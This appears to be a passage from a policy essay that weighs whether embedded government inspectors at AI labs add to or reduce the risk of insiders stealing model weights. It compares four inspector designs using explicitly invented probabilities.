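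### When inspectors catch other insiders

In the invented example, a lab claimed that only 60 people could copy its weights, but the inspector found 11 more: five who had changed teams and six administrators who could give themselves access. If each has a p of 1 in 10,000, removing their access lowers the risk by 0.11 percentage points a year. Six inspectors with the same p and access to the weights raise it by 0.06 points. Inspectors as reliable as the staff therefore offset the risk they add once they have removed access from as many people as there are inspectors with access, whatever B is. A very secure lab may have no unnecessary access to remove.

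The insider problem at the labs looks much larger on Dean's figures. He assumes that about 0.5% of the staff with privileged access at the leading American company leak sensitive information to the other side, as spies or under pressure, and that this share peaks at 1% in 2026. With about 1,000 such employees, 0.5% is about five people. That rate is roughly in line with spying among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project.

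These people leak secrets but may not be able to steal weights, so 0.5% can't serve as p. The comparison still works, though. If inspectors are as likely to be compromised as employees, adding six of them to a lab with 1,000 employees raises the insider risk by about 0.6%, while catching one of the five spies lowers it by 20%. Applying Dean's high rate to the inspectors while assuming a low B for the lab would be a mistake, because the same rate among employees would raise B too.

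Inspectors are poorly placed to catch spies. They can notice an engineer who opens the weight store at odd hours, but they won't know about his bank account or whom he meets in hotels. They could take their suspicion to the lab's security staff or to the FBI, which would presumably move faster on a report from a government inspector.

### Comparing four designs

Comparing the designs requires a guess for r as well as for i. In the table, a person who can't reach the weights has a p of 1 in 100,000, and a cleared specialist who can reach them has a p of 1 in 10,000. Records add 0.01% a year if they stay at the lab and 0.1% if the reviewers keep them on their own systems. All of these values and each r are invented.

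| Design | i | r | Yearly risk if B is 5% | Yearly risk if B is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspectors | 0 | 0 | 5.00% | 0.50% |
| Six inspectors without access to weights | 0.016% | 10% | 4.52% | 0.47% |
| Three cleared specialists with supervised access to weights | 0.040% | 12% | 4.44% | 0.48% |
| Six remote reviewers who keep their own records | 0.106% | 3% | 4.95% | 0.59% |

The cleared team is slightly ahead at the weaker lab and slightly behind at the stronger one. If its r were 9% instead of 12%, it would be behind at both labs, and at 15% it would be ahead at both, so the table doesn't show which option is better. Both options are clearly better than having no inspectors if B is 5%. If B is 0.5%, the gain is two or three hundredths of a point, which is too small to measure.

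*Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* describes the same dilemma for auditors, whose access to the weights allows a better audit but might leak the model. It proposes that auditors work in sealed reading rooms like those intelligence agencies use. Such rooms suit three specialists who need the weights for a few days a year, but would be a poor workplace for six residents, who learn much of what they know by talking to engineers.

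Remote review does badly mainly because of where the records are kept. If the reviewers worked on the lab's own laptops and left their findings on its servers, i would fall to 0.016%. The yearly risk would then be 4.87% at the weaker lab and almost unchanged at the stronger one, though distance would still limit what the reviewers find.

RAND advises labs to bring in skilled outside attackers to test their security, which a lab can do without embedded inspectors. So r should count only the risk that the lab and its hired testers would not have removed anyway. If they would have removed half the risk now counted in r within the year, every r in the table is halved. Six inspectors without access to the weights would still be worth having at both labs, the three cleared specialists only at the weaker one, and the remote reviewers with their own archive at neither.
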